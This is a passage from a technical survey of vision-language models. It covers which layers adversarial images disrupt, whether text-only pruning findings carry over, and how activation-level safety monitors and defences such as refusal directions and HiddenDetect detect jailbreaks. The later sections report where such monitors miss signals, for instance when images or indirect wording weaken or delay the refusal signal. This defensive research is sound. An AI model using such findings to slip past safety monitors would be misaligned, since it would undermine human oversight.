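| Model | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.851 | 0.410 | 0.917 | 0.977 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.838 | 0.733 | 0.814 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.889 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.892 |

The middle layers were the most sensitive in all three models, but the gap was large only in LLaVA-1.5. In Qwen2.5-VL, the early, middle and late results differed by just 0.033, and the late layers were slightly more sensitive than the middle ones on questions from VQAv2. Kim and colleagues also describe the middle layers as the most vulnerable for queries and keys, but in LLaVA-1.5, patterns aimed at early queries and keys affected object naming more than those aimed at middle ones.

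These depths are all inside the image encoder, which in these tests processed the picture before any text was present, so the result can't show where the models combine the picture with a question. The vulnerability also seems to come from the encoder rather than any particular language model, since a single pattern misled both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which had the same encoder but different language models.

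In the last column of the table, patterns aimed at all layers had the least effect, even though those layers include the middle ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the more robust layers dilute the attack. But the broader search could also have produced a pattern as damaging as the one aimed at the middle layers, and it did not. The scores therefore depend partly on the search's objective. Every pattern also enters at the pixels and passes through the whole encoder, whichever layers it targets, so the table compares the effects of different patterns rather than the effects of equal disturbances at different depths.

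Other measures point to different depths. In a vision transformer, *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that adversarial effects stayed local in layers 0 to 2, began to spread in layers 3 to 8 and peaked in layers 9 to 11. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, replaced parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder with parts from a version trained to resist attacks. Replacing only the step that turns image patches into vectors raised robustness on one dataset from 0% to 55.0%, and adding the first layer's attention module raised it to 80.7%. The best layers for stopping an attack may therefore not be the ones where it does the most damage.

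### Directions that the weights shrink

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, examined weight matrices in both the image encoder and the backbone. A weight matrix stretches a hidden state in some directions and shrinks it in others. *Singular value decomposition* finds these directions and the factor for each, called its singular value. The researchers then measured how much of the hidden states lies along a chosen set of $k$ directions $v_j$:

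$$\Psi_k = \operatorname{mean}_i\,\bigl[\cos^2(h_i, v_1) + \dots + \cos^2(h_i, v_k)\bigr]$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, and the mean covers all positions. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first number of a hidden state by 3 and the second by 0.01. For the state (4, 3), which has length 5, the share along the direction the matrix shrinks is (3/5)² = 0.36. If altered pixels turn the state into (3, 4), that share rises to 0.64. The state's length is still 5, but the matrix's output shrinks from (12, 0.03) to (9, 0.04).

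Strong shrinking is common in real models. In about a quarter of the matrices outside the attention modules of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, the smallest singular value was below 0.001. In Gemma 3, the share was 12%.

The researchers attacked 100 pictures with an existing method that does not target these directions. In two types of matrix in the feed-forward networks, the hidden states moved towards the ten directions that the matrix shrinks most, while their share along the ten directions it stretches most stayed the same or fell. Attention layers did not show this pattern.

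The study points to a type of module, and to lost information instead of an amplified disturbance. It does not identify a layer where small changes grow most, and it provides little evidence about depth. The researchers tracked the drift during attacks on Gemma 3, but the published curves cover only two images and the first block that processes image and text together.

They also did not test whether random noise causes the same drift. If ordinary hidden states have very small components in the directions that a matrix shrinks, almost any disturbance will add to those components.

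### Adversarial images in the backbone

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, followed altered photographs through the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where text is present. The changes were meant to make the model mention a coconut. At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to find the rank of "coconut" among 152,064 vocabulary entries. A negative shift means that the word moved closer to the top than it was for the original photograph:

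| Outcome | Photographs | Shift after the connector | Shift at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder reached the target, model mentioned it | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Encoder reached the target, model did not mention it | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Encoder did not reach the target | 50 (sampled from 153) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder distorts all the photographs by a similar amount and that the backbone determines whether the attack succeeds. In the resistant photographs, the shift changed sign around layers 15 to 18 of 28, a relative depth of 0.54 to 0.64.

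The grouping undermines this conclusion. The researchers classified photographs as resistant when the attack failed to bring the encoder's output close enough to the target, so these photographs already differed from the others before the backbone. The model's answers differed between the two groups where the encoder's output did reach the target, yet the shifts at the last layer were similar. The researchers also say that the backbone amplified the signal in the first group, although the shift shrank from 5,724 to 3,754 places.

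The depth of the sign change is also uncertain, because the logit lens often fails to read image tokens before a relative depth of about 0.7. Activation patching could have tested whether these layers cause the difference, but the researchers could not get it to work on this model.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, used layer-wise probing to select layers 13 to 15 of MiniGPT4-Vicuna as those most involved in fusing image and text information.

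### Why a vulnerable layer need not be a fusion layer

A sudden jump in the size of adversarial changes at one layer is not evidence that image and text merge there, because image classifiers, which process no text, show such jumps too. Yun and colleagues tested 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, using harmless image changes to set a normal limit on growth at each layer. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more layers, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. The second figure is low partly because harmless changes set the limit. The largest jump accounted for about 70% of the summed growth factors.

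A layer may also be sensitive because it amplifies any change, adversarial or not. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) found that a classifier's sensitivity to random noise peaked at the third layer, while its sensitivity to adversarial changes kept rising from layer to layer.

Errors in early layers can also do more damage because they pass through more of the network, and any later layer can make them worse. In a 32-layer network, an error at layer 3 passes through 29 more layers, while an error at layer 31 passes through only one. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) found that disturbing a classifier's shallow layers reduced accuracy more than disturbing its deep ones.

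An attack's goal can determine which layers look vulnerable. *VIP* (2025) used adversarial changes to images to keep models from extracting information from particular patches. In BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, encoder layers up to layer 24, including the earliest, were useful for this because each image token there still attends mainly to itself and its neighbours. Kim and colleagues also attacked InstructBLIP, but they wanted to disrupt the whole answer and found the middle layers most useful.

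Finally, some layers have more accuracy to lose. *TIVS* (2026) passed features from four encoder depths through the same frozen connector, then replaced them with random values. Accuracy fell most, by 35.4 points, at the second-to-last layer, which the connector normally reads, but it started at 87.5% there. At the eighth layer from the end, it started at 58.3%. Random guessing on these yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, so a similar loss was hardly possible. The test also had only 48 questions.

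### Comparing with equal-sized random noise

A better test would add random noise at every layer, scaled to the size of the adversarial difference at that layer, and measure how much each grows by the next layer. The results for three layers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Growth of the adversarial difference | Growth of equal-sized noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
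| 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Layer 12 would look the most vulnerable without the noise comparison, but it amplifies noise as well as adversarial changes. Only layer 20 responds specifically to the adversarial change. Researchers could also measure how the noise affects the final answer, to see how much of the damage at each depth comes simply from the number of layers that follow. They could rule out an effect of the search for adversarial images by testing every layer with the same altered pictures, made without targeting any layer.

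*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) made a similar comparison in an image classifier. Adversarial changes to the pixels grew faster through the network than random changes of the same initial size. In the third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. But the adversarial changes were already larger by that stage, so the noise needs to be rescaled at every layer to match them. Zhu and Wu's noise test on vision-language models did not include an adversarial comparison.

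The strength of the noise can also change the result, so the test needs several noise levels. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that weak random noise moved CLIP's representations of adversarial images less than those of clean ones, and that adversarial images became vulnerable only under stronger noise.

Tests of which layers are vulnerable should also include realistic disturbances. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced what the attention and feed-forward modules add at image positions. Zeros and random noise did more immediate damage than an average activation. Activations from real image tokens sometimes worked well but gave less stable results. Differences caused by harmless edits to a picture, like those Yun and colleagues used, would be a useful second comparison.

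A layer that responds only to adversarial changes may still be processing only the image. To study fusion, researchers could apply activation patching to the original and altered pictures, and look for the backbone layer after which swapping the image tokens no longer changes the answer. Adversarial pairs suit this experiment because the two pictures are almost identical but lead to different answers. Swapping inside the image encoder would reveal nothing about fusion, because the encoder has no text tokens to leave unswapped.

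## Whether layer importance in text-only models carries over

The backbone of a concatenation model starts out as a text-only language model, so earlier research on which layers matter in text-only models could help identify the important layers of a vision-language model. Some of those results also hold for images, but others fail because image and text tokens require different processing at the same layer.

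### What researchers found in text-only models

A tokenizer may split "sweater" into "swe" and "ater", neither of which means much alone. Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that a language model's first layers combine such pieces into words and phrases. Cheng and colleagues (2025) and Skean and colleagues (2025) found the most abstract representations of meaning in the middle layers. Palacios and colleagues build on these findings.

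The evidence about late layers comes mostly from *pruning*, which means removing parts of a trained model to make it smaller and faster. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by how much it changes the hidden states. Their *Block Influence* score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_i \cos\left(h_i^{\ell-1},\, h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

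Suppose a layer adds (0, 1) to the hidden state (1, 0). The result is (1, 1), its cosine similarity to the input is 0.71, and the score is 0.29. If the hidden state is (10, 0), the same addition gives (10, 1) and a score of 0.005. Hidden states in these models get longer with depth, so late layers tend to score low even when they add as much as early ones.

Men and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring layers from several models without any retraining. These are some of their results after removing about a quarter of the parameters from two Llama 2 models:

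| Test | 7B, full | 7B, pruned | 13B, full | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 52.2 for the larger pruned model on MMLU.)

The least important layers were in the middle and later parts of the network, while the first layers and the last one mattered more. Removing the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's feed-forward network raised it to 12.35, but removing only its attention module raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward network works as part of the output layer that chooses the next word.

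In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed a block of similar layers and then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. In some models, they could remove up to half the layers before performance on question-answering tests fell much. One explanation they offer is that the shallow layers store much of the knowledge these questions require.

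Attention sinks may be part of the reason. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads that attend mostly to the first token are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing them hardly changes accuracy.

But removing late layers lowers performance much more on some tests than on others. In the table, the smaller model kept almost all of its MMLU score but lost nearly all its ability to write summaries. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that only the first few layers are critical when a model just assigns probabilities to given answers, but that it also needs the middle and deeper layers when it has to write the answer, especially for reasoning.

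*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer could sharply lower scores in mathematics and programming, and that the layers responsible differed between model families. Summaries stayed largely stable, unlike in the experiment by Men and colleagues, who removed about nine layers at once from the smaller model. Even text-only models therefore have no fixed list of important layers that could carry over to vision-language models.

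### The same layers, different tokens

Palacios and colleagues made the sharpest comparison by applying layer skipping to both text and images. Skipping only a few early layers brought performance close to chance on six text-only benchmarks, which covered school science, exam questions and common sense. When image tokens skipped the first six layers, however, the models kept over 90% of the benefit they got from images.

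A layer's importance therefore depends on which tokens it is processing. In layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5, the text tokens still need the layer's processing, while the image tokens could pass through unchanged. The LatentLens results suggest that the image encoder has already given image tokens the kind of context that words pick up in these early layers.

The two tests, however, differ in which tokens skip the layer. When the image tokens skip a layer, the question and the last token still go through it. In the text-only test, the whole prompt skips the layer, including the last token, which has to produce the answer. Skipping the layer at the last token could cause some of the collapse. A closer comparison would replace the image with a caption and let only the caption's tokens skip the early layers. If performance still collapsed, the difference would have to come from whether the skipped tokens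 are image or text tokens.

Text and image tokens behave more alike later in the network. For text-only prompts, the network tolerated losing four consecutive layers at a time from its second half. Image tokens could also skip layers near the end without harm, though by then the text tokens already contain most of the image information needed for a short answer.

### Training only the middle layers

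Palacios and colleagues also tested the importance of the middle layers by changing which ones learn. They repeated the visual instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, using 665,000 training examples for the first model and 780,000 for the second. In one version they trained only a middle block of the backbone, and in another they trained all the backbone's other layers. The connector learned in both versions, as did OneVision's image encoder. The table gives the scores as percentages of those of a fully trained model:

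| Tests | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, all others | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching images with captions | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All image tests | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Text-only tests | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |

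The position of the trained layers mattered more than their number. In LLaVA, training 11 middle layers worked better than training the other 21 together. In OneVision, the two blocks compared had 18 layers each. Among blocks of eight consecutive layers trained at different depths, those in the early-to-middle part of the network worked best.

LLaVA's result is harder to interpret because training its outer layers also lowered its scores on questions without images (last row of the table). Nearly all of that drop came from two of the six tests, CommonsenseQA (60.5 to 41.9) and MMLU (41.6 to 35.5). Both usually ask for the letter of the correct option, so this version of LLaVA may simply have become worse at choosing letters. That could explain some of its loss on multiple-choice questions about images, but not the similar loss on open-ended ones. OneVision's text-only scores hardly changed,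 so its smaller gap is more clearly specific to questions with images.

A comparison between benchmarks also suggests that the gap is visual. Palacios and colleagues measured how much each benchmark depends on the image:

$$\text{image reliance} = \frac{\text{score with image} - \text{score without image}}{\text{score with image}}$$

InternVL2-8B, for example, scores 48.3 with images and 42.0 without them on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, which gives a reliance of 0.13. On CountBench, where it has to count objects, it scores 58.7 with images and 7.9 without, a reliance of 0.87. The researchers averaged reliance over four models. Across 18 benchmarks, training the middle layers tended to have a larger advantage where reliance was higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for both LLaVA and OneVision.

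Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If training the wrong layers removes 10% of the benefit a model gets from images, its score falls by 1.3% on a benchmark with a reliance of 0.13 and by 8.7% on one with a reliance of 0.87. The correlation is therefore good evidence that training the middle layers improves the use of images, but weaker evidence that those layers are especially important for image-heavy questions.

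The experiment identifies where new learning is most useful, which is different from where the model processes information, because a layer that learns nothing new during tuning still processes every token. LLaVA reached 93.7% of full performance with its middle layers unchanged from text-only training, so those layers could already process much of the connector's output. Training only the connector would help show how much the outer layers contributed.

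### Pruning scores that pick the wrong layers

In *Short-LVLM*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2025) found that pruning scores of the kind used for text-only models did not reliably identify the layers that LLaVA-1.5-7B can do without. They scored layers by cosine similarity, as in Block Influence, using only text tokens, only image tokens or all tokens. When they removed 20% of the layers using scores from only one kind of token, performance on four benchmarks fell by about 30%, worse than when they removed layers at random. Scores from all tokens were only slightly better.

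Image tokens can skip the early layers, so a score based on them might mark those layers as removable. But deleting a layer also removes it for text tokens, which need it. Image vectors are also very long, which would add to the problem, as in the example with (10, 0). This can't fully explain the failure, because scores based on text tokens failed too. Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to irrelevant tokens, which add noise to the average. They got better results by scoring layers with only the 10% of tokens that received the most attention.

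Protecting the first half of the network may have helped more than choosing better tokens. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues removed layers only from the second half. The importance score computed from all tokens worked reasonably well there. Removing 20% of the layers lowered LLaVA's MMBench score from 64.3 to 61.4, compared with 62.5 when tokens were selected by attention. The conclusion about protecting the first half depends on whether the earlier test allowed layers to be removed from anywhere in the network, which it may have.

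The full method also adjusts the weights of a nearby layer to compensate for each layer it removes. With 30% of its layers removed, LLaVA still scored 64.2 on MMBench. So late layers can still be removed from a vision-language model, at least for benchmarks with short answers. This doesn't mean that the removed layers did nothing, since the adjusted layers partly compensated for them.

Ma and colleagues also argue that vision-language models are more fragile than text-only ones. When they removed a random 20% of layers, Qwen-VL-Chat kept 65.8% of its performance, while the text-only Qwen kept 85.1%. But they tested Qwen-VL-Chat on questions about images and Qwen on language tasks, so the different tests could explain the gap. Giving both models the same text-only questions would show whether adding images made the backbone more fragile.

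### Mathematics needs more layers

Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, asked whether the layers that can be removed differ by task. They gave Qwen3-VL models two sets of prompts about images, one mathematical and one for tasks such as captioning and counting. For each set, they ranked the layers by how little each changed the hidden states. They always kept the first and last layers, and fine-tuned each pruned model on 200,000 examples, half of them homework problems.

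The table shows five of their seven tests for the 4-billion-parameter model, after they removed a quarter of the remaining layers using the mathematical ranking:

| Test | Before pruning | After pruning | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapask (photographed homework) | 50.8 | 16.0 | −69% |
| NuminaMath (competition problems) | 73.5 | 25.7 | −65% |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 92.7 | 92.0 | −1% |
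| RealWorldQA (spatial questions) | 71.5 | 70.5 | −1% |
| VStar (small visual details) | 81.7 | 82.7 | +1% |

(ChartQA, a test of reading charts, fell by 62%, but the unpruned model also did much worse on it after the same fine-tuning.)

With a quarter of those layers missing, the model could still find small details in a picture, so the loss in mathematics is unlikely to be a general loss of vision. The drop in mathematics resembles the text-only results, in which mathematics and programming suffered most. But the mathematical problems require longer answers, and a small error in an early step can ruin the rest. The experiment can't separate the effect of difficult reasoning from the effect of longer answers.

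The evidence that each task has its own removable layers is weaker. With only 10% of the layers removed, the mathematical ranking beat random removal in the 2-billion-parameter model, with a score of 28.2 compared with 17.1 on Snapask, a mathematics benchmark. In the larger model, the same ranking did worse than random removal, with 35.8 compared with 37.1, while a ranking based on CKA reached 40.2.

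The paper's explanation of its rankings is also hard to follow. Khaki and colleagues report that mathematical prompts change the hidden states most in the middle-to-late layers, which should protect those layers from removal. Yet they also say the mathematical ranking mostly removes late layers. Both could be true if the changes are concentrated in the middle layers and shrink towards the end, but the label "middle-to-late" is too broad to show whether this is the case.

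### Layers that connect one stage to the next

A layer might change the hidden states very little and still prepare them for a later stage. In *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to protect such layers from pruning by looking at how tokens group together. They connect every token to its 15 nearest neighbours at each layer, then track clusters and loops in the resulting networks across all layers. If most of the structure at one layer also exists at many others, they treat that layer as redundant.

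Early layers introduced more new structure, while middle and deep layers overlapped more. At 50% sparsity, LLaVA-NeXT kept 91.6% of its performance, compared with 87.4% with LLM-Streamline, a cosine-similarity method from text-only models. The individual scores in the paper average 94.7% and 89.3%, so the summary figures are not exact, but the ranking is the same.

The result supports looking at more than neighbouring layers when deciding which to remove. It doesn't directly show that the protected layers connect two stages, because a better ranking could have other causes. Researchers could test this by removing one supposed connecting layer and checking whether the next stage fails. The small loss at 50% is also surprising because Khaki and colleagues' models lost much more at 40%, even after fine-tuning, although the models and most of the tests differ.

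### When switching off a layer helps

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, found that models do better on some tasks when one layer's attention module is disabled. They tested each layer in turn by setting the module's weights to zero, so that the layer could no longer move information between positions. In a 32-layer LLaVA-NeXT model, 54.1% of the tasks in MMMU improved by more than 5% with the best layer to disable for each task. In a Qwen model, 75.6% did.

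These shares probably exaggerate the effect. MMMU's validation set has only 30 questions per subject, so one or two more correct answers can raise a score by over 5%. With 32 layers to choose from, some improvements of this size would occur by luck.

The researchers also ran a fairer test. They used 10, 15 or 20 questions from a task to choose a layer, then measured accuracy on other questions from that task. The table shows the average change over ten tasks, in percentage points:

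| Questions used to choose the layer | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.9 | +1.7 |
| 15 | +5.4 | +1.4 |
| 20 | +2.7 | −0.3 |

The largest gain, 16.6 points, was for Qwen on questions about maps. The published scores are consistent with a test of 42 questions, so Qwen would have answered seven more correctly. The gain was this large only when the researchers used 15 questions to choose the layer. It was 2.4 points when they used 10, and there was no gain when they used 20. They had also picked tasks on which the models did poorly, so the averages don't apply to tasks in general.

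Other evidence suggests that the pattern is not entirely due to chance. Liu and colleagues also disabled attention by making all its weights equal, and the results for each layer and task correlated strongly with those from zeroing. Tasks that need similar skills, such as arithmetic and word problems, also responded similarly to the loss of the same layers. But the layers that hurt performance differed between models, even for the same task.

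Feed-forward networks behaved differently. Zeroing one in an early layer or in the last layer made performance collapse on every task, while zeroing one in most middle layers did little harm and brought no real gains. The last-layer result matches the text-only finding for Llama 2, where the feed-forward network in the last layer mattered far more than attention.

Switching off a layer's attention removes attention from text to image, but also attention within the question, within the image and to attention sinks. An improvement therefore does not show that the layer's fusion of image and text was harmful. Blocking only attention from the question to the image at the same layer would show whether the gain is related to fusion.

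### Which findings carry over

Sorted by how well they survive the addition of images, the main findings look like this:

| Finding in text-only models | With images | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers hold the most general meaning | Carries over | Image and caption versions of a prompt align there, and visual training helps most there |
| The last feed-forward network is essential | Carries over | Every task collapses without it |
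| Models can't skip the early layers | Fails for image tokens | The image encoder has already done much of the equivalent work |
| Low-scoring layers are safe to remove | Fails | Scores from text, image or all tokens can choose badly |
| Many late layers are removable | Depends on the task | Short answers survive, but mathematics suffers badly |
| A given layer is expendable | Depends on the task and model | Removing it can help one task and harm another |

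The findings that carry over from text-only models are about broad regions of the network or its very end. Findings about particular layers carry over much less reliably. For example, a layer that researchers have tied to refusals in a text-only model needs to be tested again when the input includes images.

### What pruning scores measure

Pruning scores measure how much a layer changes the hidden states, while fusion studies test whether a layer moves or combines particular information. The two can give very different results. In the dog example, suppose the prompt has 576 image tokens and 20 text tokens. One layer copies the dog's colour to "dog", which turns that token's hidden state by 30 degrees and leaves all the others unchanged. Another layer turns every hidden state by 5 degrees without moving any image information.

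| Layer | Change at "dog" | Change at every other token | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the colour to "dog" | 0.134 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Turns every state slightly | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |

A pruning method would remove the first layer, even though it is the one that fuses image and text. Averaging only over the text tokens would raise the layer's score to 0.0067, so the method would keep it. But the score still would not show whether the change at "dog" came from the image or from the word before it.

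Layers that matter for reasoning in text-only models can also have low Block Influence scores. *CircuitProbe* (2026) looks for layers that improve reasoning when the model runs them twice, and finds that Block Influence does not reliably identify them.

Deleting a layer and measuring the drop in performance avoids the problem of averaging, but it removes the layer's processing of text tokens, its processing of image tokens, and the transfer of information between them all at once. Researchers could separate these effects by removing each one alone, at the same layer and on the same questions. If deleting the layer lowered accuracy by 20 points but blocking attention from text to image there changed nothing, the layer would be important for some reason other than transfer.

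## Monitoring and defending intermediate activations

A monitor only reads hidden states, while an activation-level *defence* changes them so that the model refuses or leaves out harmful content. Both require choosing a layer and a position, and researchers worked out many of the usual choices on text-only models.

### Reading and changing a refusal signal

A monitor can be a linear probe trained on harmful and harmless requests. It can also measure how far a hidden state lies along a *refusal direction*. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controls whether a text-only model refuses. To find such a direction, researchers average the last token's hidden states at one layer over harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

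$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Suppose the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 0), so the score is the first number of the hidden state. A new request with the state (2.6, 4) scores 2.6, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm. A defence can also shift states along this direction. Moving the state (1.2, 4) by 1.5 gives (2.7, 4), which should make a refusal more likely.

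A model can refuse a harmful request, so predicting an unsafe answer is a different and harder task than detecting the request. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) makes this distinction and reports that, among harmful requests to a Llama model, a probe at one fixed layer predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with a ROC-AUC of 0.973. Most monitors for vision-language models have only had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

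### HiddenDetect

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a monitor that needs no trained classifier. They collected a model's answers to harmful requests with images and listed common refusal words such as "sorry". They then applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and added any new refusal-related words among the top five to the list, repeating this until few new words appeared. The published list has 20 entries, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "unfortunately".

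The *refusal vector* $r$ has one number for each entry in the vocabulary: 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others. With $O$ for the output matrix and $h^{\ell}$ for the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, the refusal score at that layer is

$$F_\ell = \cos(O\,h^{\ell},\, r)$$

In a simple example, the vocabulary is "sorry", "illegal", "dog" and "the", and the refusal vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). If the lens gives these words scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the refusal score is 0.89. Scores of 1, 0, 3 and 1 give a refusal score of 0.21.

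To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues used six unsafe and six safe prompts, with images in four of each six. At each layer, they averaged the refusal scores for each group and subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one. The range runs from the first layer where this difference exceeds its value at the final layer to the last such layer. For example, if the differences in a five-layer model were 0.01, 0.05, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, the range would cover the second layer to the fourth. In LLaVA-1.6-7B it covered layers 16 to 29, a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.9. The monitor calculates the area under the curve of refusal scores over this range and flags a prompt if the area exceeds a threshold.

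The table gives its ROC-AUC on two sets of text prompts and two sets that mostly use images. The last column gives the average for GradSafe, the strongest of the other methods in the paper's main comparison:

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
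| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The choice of layers mattered most for harmful text inside images. On FigImg, a simplified version of the score reached 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 (chance level) with only the layers outside the chosen range.

The image results are probably too favourable. The unsafe prompts came from attack benchmarks, while the safe ones came from MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, so a monitor could separate the two partly by the style of the pictures and questions. Some of the prompts used to choose the layers also had harmful text written in the picture, like those in the attack benchmarks. XSTest is a harder test because its safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones, but it contains no images.

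### Later and weaker signals

Jiang and colleagues also compared how the refusal score changes from layer to layer for different versions of a harmful request. Direct requests gave the strongest scores. Indirectly worded requests gave weaker scores that peaked in later layers, and adding a generated image to them moved the peak even later. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late. The researchers conclude that image input delays the model's safety mechanism, whereas in text-only models the shallow and middle layers are often enough to detect a harmful request.

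The image is not the only cause of the delay, because direct requests with a matching image still gave strong scores. The delay appeared when an image accompanied indirect wording. The contrast with text-only models comes from earlier research, since the paper's own experiments compare different prompts within vision-language models.

The difference between unsafe and safe prompts grew in the middle layers and shrank towards the end. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety features first appear in "mid-level multimodal fusion layers". They inferred the link to fusion without measuring where image information moves into the text. In LLaVA-1.5, a close relative of their model, removing image information did the most damage at a relative depth of about 0.25, well before the range they chose.

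The refusal score could also make the signal look later than it is, because it relies on the logit lens, which detected answers at LLaVA-1.5's last token in later layers than a trained probe did. A trained probe might likewise detect harmful requests before layer 16.

They also tried to confirm the role of layers 16 to 29 by making the weights there 10% larger. The model then rejected 47 harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 33. But they did not report the same test on other layers, so the increase may not be specific to these.

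A measurement that doesn't use the logit lens also supports the finding that the refusal signal is weaker for images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-VL-32B from average hidden states. In the late layers, the signal was strongest for harmful text and only moderate for harmful images.

A weaker signal does not always mean that more attacks succeed. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with the same harmful instructions as typed text and as text drawn in an image. The typed versions succeeded in 50.7% of cases and the drawn ones in 40.6%. Part of the gap came from models misreading the images, but without those cases the rates were still 50.9% and 42.3%. Success rates for the two formats differed by 50.5 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 but by only 0.8 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so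 HiddenDetect's results, which come from three older models, may not apply to newer ones.

Wang and colleagues also compared two kinds of picture, paired with matched harmful requests, in Gemma-3-12B. The last token's hidden states diverged most sharply between the two kinds at layer 42 of 48, a relative depth of 0.88. A monitor placed at this model's middle layers could miss much of that difference.

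Signals can also appear late in the answer rather than late in the network. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, found that models under attack sometimes began a harmful answer and added a refusal or warning near its end. They suggest that image information gradually moves into the generated text, but they measured only where the refusals appeared. Their defence checks the model's final-layer hidden states at regular intervals during the answer. When a classifier detects harm, the defence inserts trained vectors that steer the model towards refusing.

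### Changing early, middle or late layers

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared layers as places to apply a defence. They first blocked small groups of layers and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. This rate rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision. Since attacks succeeded more often without these layers, the layers were probably helping the models to refuse, although the paper describes them as pathways for unsafe behaviour.

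Their defence changes the output of the feed-forward networks. It looks for directions $u$ along which activations vary much more during attacks than during harmless use:

$$\lambda = \frac{u^{\top} C_{\text{attack}}\, u}{u^{\top} C_{\text{harmless}}\, u}$$

Each $C$ is a covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary. If the variance along a direction is 8 during attacks and 2 during harmless use, $\lambda$ is 4. The defence removes the 256 directions with the highest $\lambda$ and adds back part of a typical harmless activation. It computes separate directions for image tokens and text tokens, then combines the two corrections.

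On MM-SafetyBench, this lowered attack success from 36.5% to 9.1% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 36.3% to 8.7% in Qwen2.5-VL. Fu and colleagues then applied the defence at different depths. These are the mean attack success rates, with the layers in brackets:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
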